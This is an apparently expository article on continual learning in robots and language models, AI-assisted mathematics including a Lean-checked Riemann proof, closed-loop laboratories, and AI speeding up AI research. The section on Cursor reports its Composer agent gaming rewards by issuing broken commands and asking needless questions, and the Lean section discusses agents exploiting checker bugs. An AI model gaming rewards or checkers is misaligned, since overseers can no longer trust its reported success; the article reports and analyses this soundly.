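Success on the short tasks fell by 30.9 points in all, 27.6 of them in the second phase. The tasks with two or three stages lost 22.8 points, or 93% of their original success. The short tasks declined even though the longer tasks are made of the same basic skills, so the robot was still training on picking things up and turning knobs.

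Success on the newest tasks also fell with each phase, from 41.5% to 4.3%. Forgetting doesn't explain this drop, because the robot had just trained on those tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that longer tasks need more data. Training a fresh model on the last phase alone would show whether the earlier phases had also made the network harder to train.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, tried to prevent forgetting with a method called LifelongVLA. It freezes the large pretrained model and adds two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights. A short-term adapter trains quickly on the new task. A long-term adapter trains more slowly, using only stored samples from old tasks and the previous model's outputs on them. The robot then uses a mixture:

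W = W₀ + γ[(1 − α)ΔW_short + αΔW_long]

W₀ denotes the frozen weights, the two ΔW terms are the adapters, and γ is a constant. A small network sets α between 0 and 1 based on the scene and the instruction, so the model can rely more on the long-term adapter for a familiar task.

The main test consisted of ten simulated tabletop tasks, which each method learned one after another.

| Method | Final success | Average forgetting |
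|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each task in turn | 7.8% | 76.8 points |
| One adapter, trained to preserve its old outputs (LwF-LoRA) | 7.8% | 72.6 points |
| Specialist modules for different skills (AtomicVLA) | 28.6% | 39.2 points |
| Information-based constraints on training (Info-VLA) | 28.6% | 21.2 points |
| Replay of stored episodes | 70.2% | 19.6 points |
| LifelongVLA | 83.2% | 11.4 points |
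| Training on all ten tasks together | 89.6% | Not applicable |

After plain fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in 78% of attempts at the last task and 0% at the other nine. Info-VLA forgot only slightly more than replay, but its final success rate was less than half of replay's because it had not learned the tasks as well to begin with. Replay accounts for most of the improvement over fine-tuning, and He and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found simple replay surprisingly effective for VLAs.

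LifelongVLA saves space by storing the frozen model's internal representation of a scene instead of the images. This cut storage from 168 to 96 MiB per task, but with a single adapter it also lowered success from 81.8% to 74.6%. Adding the second adapter raised success to 83.2%. The store holds at most 500 samples, so ten tasks with 50 samples each filled it. With 100 tasks, it would hold only five samples per task unless it were enlarged.

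He and colleagues also taught five tasks in sequence to a real robot arm. After learning all five, the arm succeeded in more than 80% of 50 trials on every task. This is encouraging, but five tasks are few for a household robot, and the researchers recommend longer sequences in varied orders.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers its old tasks. This is called *loss of plasticity*. To detect it, researchers have to compare how quickly the network learns an unfamiliar task at different points in its training.

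In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

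Models with 5 and 12 million parameters started getting worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle, while an 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh. Larger models got better at first, presumably because the other languages helped. The learning score of the largest, with 314 million parameters, improved by more than 1.5% before it began to worsen. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling the parameters allowed less than twice as much training before it started. Mixing all the languages didn't prevent the decline either.

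Leading language models are far larger than these, so the decline may take a very long time to appear in them. The robot experiments above are much too short to show whether it occurs, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues warn that even eight tasks may be too few to detect it.

### Continual backpropagation and Oak Lab

Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, published a remedy called *continual backpropagation* in *Nature* in 2024. Ordinary backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. Training starts from random weights, which give the network a variety of units to build on, but long training uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation restores it by regularly giving a few of the least useful units new random weights. Further training then strengthens the reset units that help.

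Sutton made a broader claim in the interview with Sequoia Capital, where he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But fresh units mainly address plasticity. To prevent forgetting, Sutton proposes that each weight should have its own step size:

θ′_i = θ_i − η_i ∂L_new/∂θ_i

A weight that old skills depend on heavily should have a tiny step size η_i, so that a new example hardly changes it. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, and the network would learn these step sizes along with everything else. Sutton expects the combination to produce "massively superior continual deep learning", which Oak Lab hopes to achieve in the next couple of years.

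This is still a research plan at large scale. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention another group's 2026 method for preserving both plasticity and old knowledge in models with more than a billion parameters, but its plasticity tests covered only eight tasks. In their own models, they found several symptoms of lost plasticity, such as units that had stopped responding, but no single cause that would suggest a remedy. Oak Lab's approach will also be expensive to test on a leading model, because Javed thinks the network has to use it from the start of training.

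### Language models and changing facts

Language models also have the problem that some of what they learned stops being true. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Some methods rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights. Others fine-tune the weights on examples, use RL, or compress new material into a small add-on.

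In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt, improved the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of this gain during the biology stage. *Self-distillation* trains the model on new examples while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version. It did best, and was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

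The ranking was different when the researchers used facts that had changed between monthly Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. A good method should learn the changed facts and retain the unchanged ones. Self-distillation learned the changed facts poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. GEPA learned the changed facts best but scored only 0.24 on them, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, an RL method, gained an average of only 1.6 points on the changed facts, but without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

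But GRPO did badly in a third test, in which the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. The reports contain so little relevant information that a correct prediction is often luck, and RL strengthens lucky guesses along with good reasoning. Self-distillation did better on this test. These results come from one fairly small model, and none of the eight methods looks facts up in a database, which would be the obvious approach for facts that change every month.

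Some methods also helped with tasks whose later steps depended on earlier ones, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it. With a file of advice gathered from earlier attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step sequences, compared with 32.4% without it. Every version of the system did poorly on ten-step sequences.

### A product that trains on its users

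Cursor updates both its code-completion model and its programming agent, Composer, from users' behaviour, and produces a new version of Composer every five hours. The company records how users respond to the agent's work, converts the responses into rewards and trains the model on them. It prefers this to simulated practice because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, the updates made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to survive, cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and reduced waiting times by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they come from people's actual work rather than a simulation.

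People are still essential to the process. Users supply the judgements, often just by keeping or rejecting an edit, and engineers decide how to turn these into rewards. The model also learned to exploit the rewards by issuing broken commands to avoid a negative reward, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Somebody has to look for such tricks, because people can't tell from a higher reward that the model is using them.

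It is also unclear how much of this learning lasts from one major version to the next. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open-source model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Returning to a saved model prevents damage from accumulating, and Physical Intelligence does something similar in Recap. But what the model learned from live use is then lost unless developers train it in again.

### A day of memories: LIFE

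A system can avoid overwriting its weights by storing what it learns outside them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of language models, treats traditional continual learning as just one of a larger set of methods that differ in when, where and how they update. ASPIRE's library stores programs and advice. LIFE, which AgiBot introduced in November 2026, also stores what a robot has seen.

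*Learning to Live* (AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) begins with the problem that a robot's camera records far too much. In the paper's system, LIFE, a small model picks out new events in the video and a larger model describes them. LIFE keeps the images as well as the descriptions, so it can go back for details that seemed unimportant at the time. If someone later asks about room numbers, for example, a program can search the old images for door signs and add the numbers to the records.

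LIFE can also build new tools for searching its memory. In one example, an agent had to count the booths a robot had passed that looked like one in a photograph. Its first tool counted some booths twice because the robot had returned to them. The agent then used the time and place of each sighting to merge duplicates, and the system added the corrected tool to its collection.

The evidence that such tools can be reused comes from the team's earlier system, ReSight. After building tools for three questions about an office's eighth floor, the researchers froze the collection and asked three more questions, two of them about a different floor on another day. The agent answered correctly in all 15 attempts, compared with 9 of 15 without the new tools. On another set of questions, the tools made location estimates more accurate but lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 86.6% to 82.1%. Adding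 a tool leaves the old ones intact, but it can change which one the agent uses.

To test LIFE as a whole, the team replayed 24 hours of video from a robot in an office building. LIFE kept 1,296 of the 86,400 frames in a day of video at one frame a second. Agents using the same language model then answered six questions, such as who had carried a cushion into a room, three times each.

| Available to the agent | Score out of 30 | Average time per answer |
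|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | 24 | 961.5 seconds |
| Raw recording and LIFE's memory | 28.5 | 554.7 seconds |
| LIFE's memory and tools | 29.5 | 80.6 seconds |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the memory, and the tools then made answering about seven times as fast. These times exclude the time spent building the memory. Six questions are also very few, and a replay can't show whether the memory would have improved the robot's actions.

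Stored memories are useful only if the system saved the right event and can find it again. In a separate test on everyday videos, accuracy generally fell as the recordings got longer. Careful selection helped but didn't solve the problem. On recordings of at least 20 minutes, LIFE's selection method scored 5.2 percentage points higher than evenly spaced frames.

An accurate memory can also go out of date. One user asked at 12:30 where his jacket was, and LIFE correctly found that the robot had last seen it on a pantry chair at about 12:18. He later collected it, so the same answer would have been useless that evening. LIFE records the time of each observation and can send the robot to look again, but the team acknowledges that resolving conflicts between old and new information needs more work.

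Motor skills are harder to store in words. A robot can follow a note that says to hold wine glasses lightly, but the note can't specify every adjustment as a wet glass begins to slip. Javed made a related point to Sequoia Capital about people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. A written description of walking would hardly replace that practice, and Javed cites such cases as a reason that weights must keep changing.

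### Past attempts as memory: VLRLA

VLRLA, from October 2026, stores experience that a robot can use directly in its movements. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, add a memory module to an existing robot model. After each attempt, the memory contains information about what the robot observed, what it did and what reward it received. The policy has the form

a_t ~ π_θ(a | o_t, ℓ, C_t)

where o_t is the current observation, ℓ is the instruction and C_t is the history of earlier attempts. During use, θ stays fixed and only C_t changes. GEN-1.5 also learns from its input, but from a demonstration, whereas VLRLA uses the outcomes of the robot's own attempts.

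The module has to learn beforehand how to use such a history. In simulation, Shi and colleagues recorded another robot policy's attempts in order while RL gradually improved the policy, then trained the module to predict the next actions in these sequences. Because the recorded policy kept getting better, the module often had to continue the improvement to predict well.

On six simulated tasks from its training, VLRLA raised average success from 48.6% to 66.2%. On six unfamiliar ones, it raised success from 53.3% to 60.6%, about as high as with GRPO, which changes the weights. When the researchers repeatedly gave a simpler version of VLRLA the history of only its first attempt, it improved once and then stopped, so its improvement depended on new experience. On one task, loading the history from an earlier run gave the robot an initial success rate of about 70% instead of 55%, so the gains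 can outlast a session if someone saves the history.

On a real robot arm that put fruit into bowls and onto plates, the original model succeeded in 21 of 45 attempts. VLRLA succeeded in 19 on its first try and 28 on its fourth, when it could use its experience from the first three. Most of this improvement was with apples and starfruit, which required the gripper to be in the right place. This suggests that a stored history can improve movements as well as decisions, though a gain of seven successes over the original model could be luck.

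In another, simpler test, the robot had to put a power adapter into "the plate" when there were two plates, and only the reward revealed which one was correct. Its success rate rose after the first attempt. The robot did learn from consequences, but it had already trained on placing the adapter in either plate, so it only had to remember which plate had led to a reward.

Shi and colleagues tested at most four successive attempts per fruit. A robot working for months would accumulate far more history, covering many tasks, and would need to find the relevant parts.

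### What each approach preserves

| Approach | Main cost | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old data | Storage and repeated training | Skills in the weights, including movements | Old data may be out of date |
| Freezing parts of a model | Extra weights for new skills | The frozen weights, exactly | Frozen parts can't improve, and shared adapters can still forget |
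| External memory | Searching and processing records during use | Events, facts, methods and past attempts | Missed or outdated records, and limited control of fine movements |

Replay protects skills best in the robot experiments, but its training time is a bigger burden than its storage. At 168 MiB per task, 1,000 tasks would need only about 164 GiB. Training time grows faster. If each task takes a day to learn, 100 tasks take 100 days, but retraining the robot on everything after each new task raises the total to 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 days. Developers can save most of this time by retraining less often, as Physical Intelligence did when it trained π0.7 on the experience of several specialist models, or by replaying only a small sample.

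Freezing the large model reduces the computation needed for training, but doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. LwF-LoRA trained only a small adapter, and performance on earlier tasks still fell by 72.6 points because all ten tasks changed the same adapter. Separate modules reduce this interference, but they add weights, and the robot has to choose the right module. AtomicVLA trained 226 million extra weights, more than twice as many as LifelongVLA, yet succeeded far less often.

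External memory shifts computation from training to use. LIFE processed about 173,000 input tokens per answer, which is acceptable for finding a jacket but not for adjusting a grip many times a second. However, external memory also lets people correct one record without changing the others.

A robot shouldn't preserve everything it learns. If a household moves its plates to another cupboard, replaying old recordings will keep training the robot to use the wrong one. It would make more sense to store the plates' location in a file and the skill of gripping them in the weights, using replay to preserve that skill. Neither LIFE nor LifelongVLA tests this combination.

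## New results in mathematics and the laboratory

The strong claim also says that AI has no general way to find knowledge that nobody has. This has become hard to defend in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, as Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

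It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where this sum has no value. Apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis says that ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is the usual estimate of it, the hypothesis implies

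|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · log x / 25 for every x from 2,657 upwards

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be off by at most about 1.1 million.

### Who did what in the proof

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. He also chose the approach, based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Such arguments rely on the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as often as they repeat. If the polynomial has a root repeated m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m, so more repetition gives a tighter bound.

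It is hard to find a counterpart to a repeated root for whole numbers, because that would require something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge had a simplified case in which two new ideas seemed to get around this difficulty, and he looked for a setting where they might work for the real problem. There, each repetition could be replaced by a theta lift, an operation that carries highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X such lifts, or a thousand if X is a million.

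*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge says he guided it to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he released the proof before he had mastered all its mathematics. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But it would be odd for a mathematician to understate his own part in solving this problem, so the model probably supplied many of the later ideas.

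An earlier result, which Anthropic published in August 2026, involved less human direction. People had picked the broad problem, but nobody had asked for this particular result, which Claude found while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis. Claude recognised that the result was worth keeping, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then checked it. None of the robots in the earlier experiments did anything comparable.

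### How software judged each step

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, without an ordinary paper. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand in practice, so in Lean a small program called the *kernel* checks them. The kernel accepts a step only if a fixed rule derives it from axioms, definitions and steps it has already accepted.

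The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one that mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake can also be less subtle. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

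The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect because experts had already added a carefully vetted statement of it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

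Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a full set of checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contained no added unproved assumptions. The independent checker nanoda also accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) that the result depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda checked the full exported proof at MIT in under 28 minutes.

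These precautions were meant to stop an AI agent from exploiting a bug in Lean instead of proving what it had been asked to prove. Some people worried about this because AI models became good at finding software bugs during 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug unprompted, but built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof. Such a checker is useful because a system that learns from a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the Cursor agent did when it issued broken commands to avoid a negative reward.

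### Is a proof checker a simulator?

A proof checker has the main advantages of a simulator, since each attempt takes few resources, can be repeated, and can run alongside any number of others. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Shepherd's summary in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17. The 88 hours amount to roughly a hundred years of agent time. FIND's robot arm would have needed a person's help hundreds of thousands of times over such a period.

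In that project, the main check came at the end. During the search, the agents had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising, much as mathematicians do. A checker can confirm that step 40 follows from step 39, but it can't determine whether the first 40 steps are useful. The ability to pick a good direction had to come from the models' earlier training or from people.

Unlike a skill learned in a simulator, a machine-checked proof has no sim-to-real gap. If the theorem is stated correctly and the checker has no relevant bug, the theorem is true and anyone can rely on it.

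If mathematics counts as outside simulation, the part of the claim about finding new knowledge is false. The rest of the claim is about generality, and whether the system keeps what it finds and uses it to learn more. If mathematics doesn't count, the proof doesn't refute the claim, but the claim then covers only the physical world and people. Sutton, who makes the same distinction between mathematics and the empirical world, would accept that narrower version.

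People disagree about how far this ability extends. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for this proof doesn't carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The robot results suggest that how easily a system can repeat a test matters about as much as how clear the result is. There is a definite test for whether a plate is standing in the rack, but robots still learn such tasks slowly because each attempt takes time and someone may have to clean up after a failure.

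### What remained when the proof was finished

As far as is known, Claude's weights did not change during the work. If so, a new session with the same model would start with nothing from that work unless someone supplied the files. Human mathematicians usually get better at their subject by proving a hard theorem, but there is no evidence that Claude improved in this way.

The knowledge is safely stored, and some of it was useful immediately. Mathematicians had written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if the hypothesis were true. They can now treat those consequences as theorems, so the knowledge compounds without anyone having to learn anything.

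The ideas behind the proof are harder to explain. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alpöge joked that a written explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, and had to apologise when the figure spread around the world. He also conceded that the code was full of junk. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein has used several AI models to help write a guide in ordinary mathematical language. Its second draft has 265 pages and still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright, though the Lean code as a whole proves them.

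So a correct proof existed for weeks before anyone could explain it properly. That only partly hinders others from building on the result. Another mathematician or model can use the theorem without understanding the proof, but needs the proof's ideas to prove something similar.

### Proteins designed by a general model

Researchers can test whether AI finds new facts about the physical world by having a model propose something physical and checking in a laboratory whether it works. Mathematics can't show this, since a chemical reaction doesn't follow from axioms that anyone has written down. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported such a test of general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this.

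The first experiment was to design small proteins that stick to a given target protein, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five targets. For one of them, a receptor called IL-7Rα, it first suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote programs to explore shapes and choices of amino acid, the building blocks of proteins. OpenAI carried out two rounds of laboratory tests with a protein company, Onava. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026) gives the results:

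| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New sequences for fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The task in the first row is the hardest, and GPT-6.2 also had the most help with it. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for its shapes and chose which candidates went to the laboratory, so it's impossible to say how many of the 35 successes were due to GPT-6.2. A useful control would be to give the specialised models plausible shapes from another source and count how many of those designs bind.

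The rates in the other two rows are higher because the task was easier: those antibodies already bound their targets. An antibody that is changed only a little is likely to keep working, so the rates are more impressive if the new sequences differ a lot from the old ones.

RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, achieved a hit rate of 19% in its original paper. With 322 designs, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 10.9% and 19%, but hit rates also depend on the targets and on how strongly a protein must bind to count. On the computer benchmark MotifBench, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has yet tested whether the internal model's lead holds for real proteins.

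Even with these reservations, the experiment produced new facts. Laboratory tests showed which of the 322 designs would bind, something no one could have learned by copying. But people chose the targets, and the second round set a different task instead of improving on the failures of the first. GPT-6.2 proposed the designs but didn't use the laboratory results to choose its next ones.

### Letting the results choose the next experiment

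In a *closed-loop laboratory*, software chooses a set of experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the software uses these results to choose the next set. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a large example in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and gave the model the goal of making a protein more cheaply by *cell-free synthesis*, which uses the machinery of cells in a test tube instead of living cells.

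GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients for producing a protein, analysed how much protein each one yielded, and proposed new mixtures. In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the previous best published method. Classical search methods fit a statistical model to the results and pick the next experiment by formula. GPT-5 could also draw on its knowledge of biochemistry, and partway through the project it got a web browser and relevant papers. The improvement therefore came from both reading and experiment.

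In the laboratory, nobody has to restore the scene between attempts, as people did for nearly all the robots. Each plate has many small wells, and each attempt uses a new one, so it can't spoil the next. An instrument can measure success directly if the protein glows, as this one did. The loop was still not fully automatic, because people handled the reagents and improved the laboratory procedures. They had also chosen the goal, and the result covers one protein in one type of reaction.

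Judging whether something is new is harder to automate. An earlier closed-loop laboratory, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixed and heated powders to make computer-predicted materials. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Models trained on published chemistry supplied the recipes for 35 of them. When the models' recipes failed, the system chose another based on computed energies and the by-products it had observed, which produced the other six.

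In 2024, Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, argued that none of the materials was new. The software had identified the powders from X-ray patterns, and in their view it had often misidentified known materials as new ones. In many cases, the predicted material had different kinds of atom in separate, orderly positions, while the powder was probably a known compound in which they were mixed at random. The dispute shows how much results outside mathematics depend on the way they are checked. Lean can't accept an old theorem as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an X-ray pattern can fit more than one material, and a system that picks the wrong one can record a false discovery.

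The six extra materials show how much the loop itself contributed. Most of the A-Lab's reported successes came from imitating published recipes, and learning from its own failures helped with a smaller number of hard cases. This fits Patel's view of imitation as a first stage.

### From one generation of models to the next

Even if a model retains nothing from its own work, its successor may learn from that work. When an AI system proves a theorem or writes useful code, people can publish the result, and developers can include it in the next model's training data. Physical Intelligence did this on a small scale when it trained π0.7 on the recorded practice of earlier robots. Language models can also help with AI research, for instance by writing code for training experiments and analysing the results.

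The Riemann proof is an example of findings passing between systems without retraining. Its timeline begins on 6 October 2026 with a version of Stepanov's argument that OpenAI had just announced, and ends on 16 November. Within those six weeks, a mathematician and another company's model developed an idea contributed by OpenAI's models. Findings also passed between agents within OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. When some agents obtained a result about a simpler set of equations, the system fed it back into the search, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex combined insights from different groups.

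The best evidence that AI is speeding up the development of its successors comes from the evaluator METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that without AI the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

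That would be a large effect, but both numbers are uncertain. The estimate rests on a combined benchmark score that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

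Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is best treated as the judgement of well-informed people who have seen data that outsiders haven't.

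The word "well-specified" also limits what the estimate covers. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and scores, so they resemble proofs more than housework. Progress on them could speed up while progress at loading a dishwasher stays slow, unless the same research also produces better robot models. ASPIRE offers some evidence that better general models can help robots too, since most of its improvement came from them.

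### Who is doing the accumulating?

One view is that people accumulated all this knowledge, using machines as tools. People chose to attack the Riemann hypothesis, paid for the computers and decided to trust the checkers. They also decide what goes into the next model's training data and when to train it. Claude's part in this process is like that of a telescope, which helps astronomers accumulate a great deal of knowledge but doesn't learn anything itself. Javed's question about simulators applies here too. If all the engineers went on holiday, the existing models could still prove theorems for a while, but it's doubtful that there would be a better model by the time the engineers returned.

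The other view is that AI has begun to accumulate knowledge and the human share is shrinking. Unlike a telescope, AI can suggest ideas, such as a chain of √X theta lifts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from METR's findings that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people, less than a year away. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

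It would be unfair to reject this view merely because no single model keeps what it learned, since human knowledge also outlives the people who found it, through books and teaching. But individual people also keep what they learn. A mathematician learns from a failed proof on Monday and does better on Tuesday, whereas Claude needs Anthropic to train a successor, or someone to put Monday's notes back into its input.

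The first view fits the present evidence better, because people still make the decisions that connect one generation to the next. The second is a prediction about how long that will last. It is most plausible for work that software can check, such as proofs and code, because ideas can be both produced and tested there without a laboratory. A successor that is better at designing proteins or loading dishwashers will need results from physical trials, which faster research on models doesn't speed up.

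## How to measure whether a system accumulates skills

To measure whether a system accumulates skills, an experimenter needs to know how much earlier learning speeds up the next task, how much human time each new skill takes, and how far the skill is from anything in the training data. A success rate alone doesn't show how much the system's learning still depends on people. A robot that loads a dishwasher correctly 90% of the time may have taught itself, or it may have learned from demonstrations that a company spent a year recording.

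### How much faster the next task goes

To measure *forward transfer*, or transfer to a new task, let N₀ be the number of attempts that a fresh copy of a robot needs to reach 80% success on the new task, and N_k the number that a copy needs after learning k other tasks. The speed-up is

S_k = N₀ / N_k

Suppose a fresh copy of the system needs 200 attempts to learn to clean a dishwasher's filter, and a copy that already has five other kitchen skills needs 125. The speed-up is 200/125, or 1.6. A value below 1 means that earlier learning slowed the new learning, as happens when a network loses plasticity.

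A single speed-up doesn't establish accumulation, because the benefit may soon level off. These invented figures show the difference:

| Tasks learned beforehand | Attempts needed by robot A | Speed-up | Attempts needed by robot B | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 125 | 1.6 | 125 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 120 | 1.7 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 118 | 1.7 | 40 | 5.0 |

Robot A learned a few generally useful habits, such as how to grip things, and then stopped benefiting. Only robot B's learning compounds. ASPIRE's library experiment did not test whether learning compounds in this way.

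The order of the tasks should differ between copies, since a list that gets easier would make any robot look like a faster learner. The experimenter should record the success rate before any practice. A robot that starts at 60% and then improves no faster than a beginner has reused an old skill, which is useful, but it hasn't become better at learning.

### How much human time a skill takes

Human minutes per skill can be written as

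M = H / (G − L)

where H is all the time people spent on the robot, G is the number of tasks it gained and L is the number it lost. A reasonable rule is to count a task as gained if success rises from below 20% to at least 80%, and as lost if it falls by the same amount. Subtracting L brings in forgetting, so a robot can't score well by replacing old skills with new ones.

Suppose people spend 300 minutes in a month on demonstrations, 200 on resetting scenes, 60 on corrections and 40 on repairs. The robot gains 12 skills and loses two, a net gain of 10, so each skill takes 600/10 = 60 minutes of human time. A company that counted only the corrections and ignored the losses could report 60/12 = 5 minutes per skill. If the robot is accumulating skills, the 60-minute figure should fall from month to month.

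A results table should have separate columns for the time a person spends helping the robot and the time they spend waiting to help. FIND's robot needed help 30 times in six hours. If each time took a minute, the person helped for 30 minutes, but if they had to stay in the room throughout, they spent 360 minutes there.

Companies more often publish the share of time that a robot works alone. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% at a laundry business, a figure that came from Physical Intelligence. In an eight-hour shift, the other 8% is about 38 minutes. That would be easy to schedule as one block, but somebody would have to stay nearby all day if the minutes were spread across the shift. The figure also doesn't measure learning, because a robot that had stopped learning could still reach 92%.

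### How new the skill is

Novelty is the hardest of the three to put a number on. One workable rule is to break each test task into its objects, movements and order of steps, look for each of these in the training data, and report success separately for three groups:

| Relation to the training data | Tasks tested | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same task with similar objects | 10 | 9 |
| Familiar parts in a new combination | 6 | 3 |
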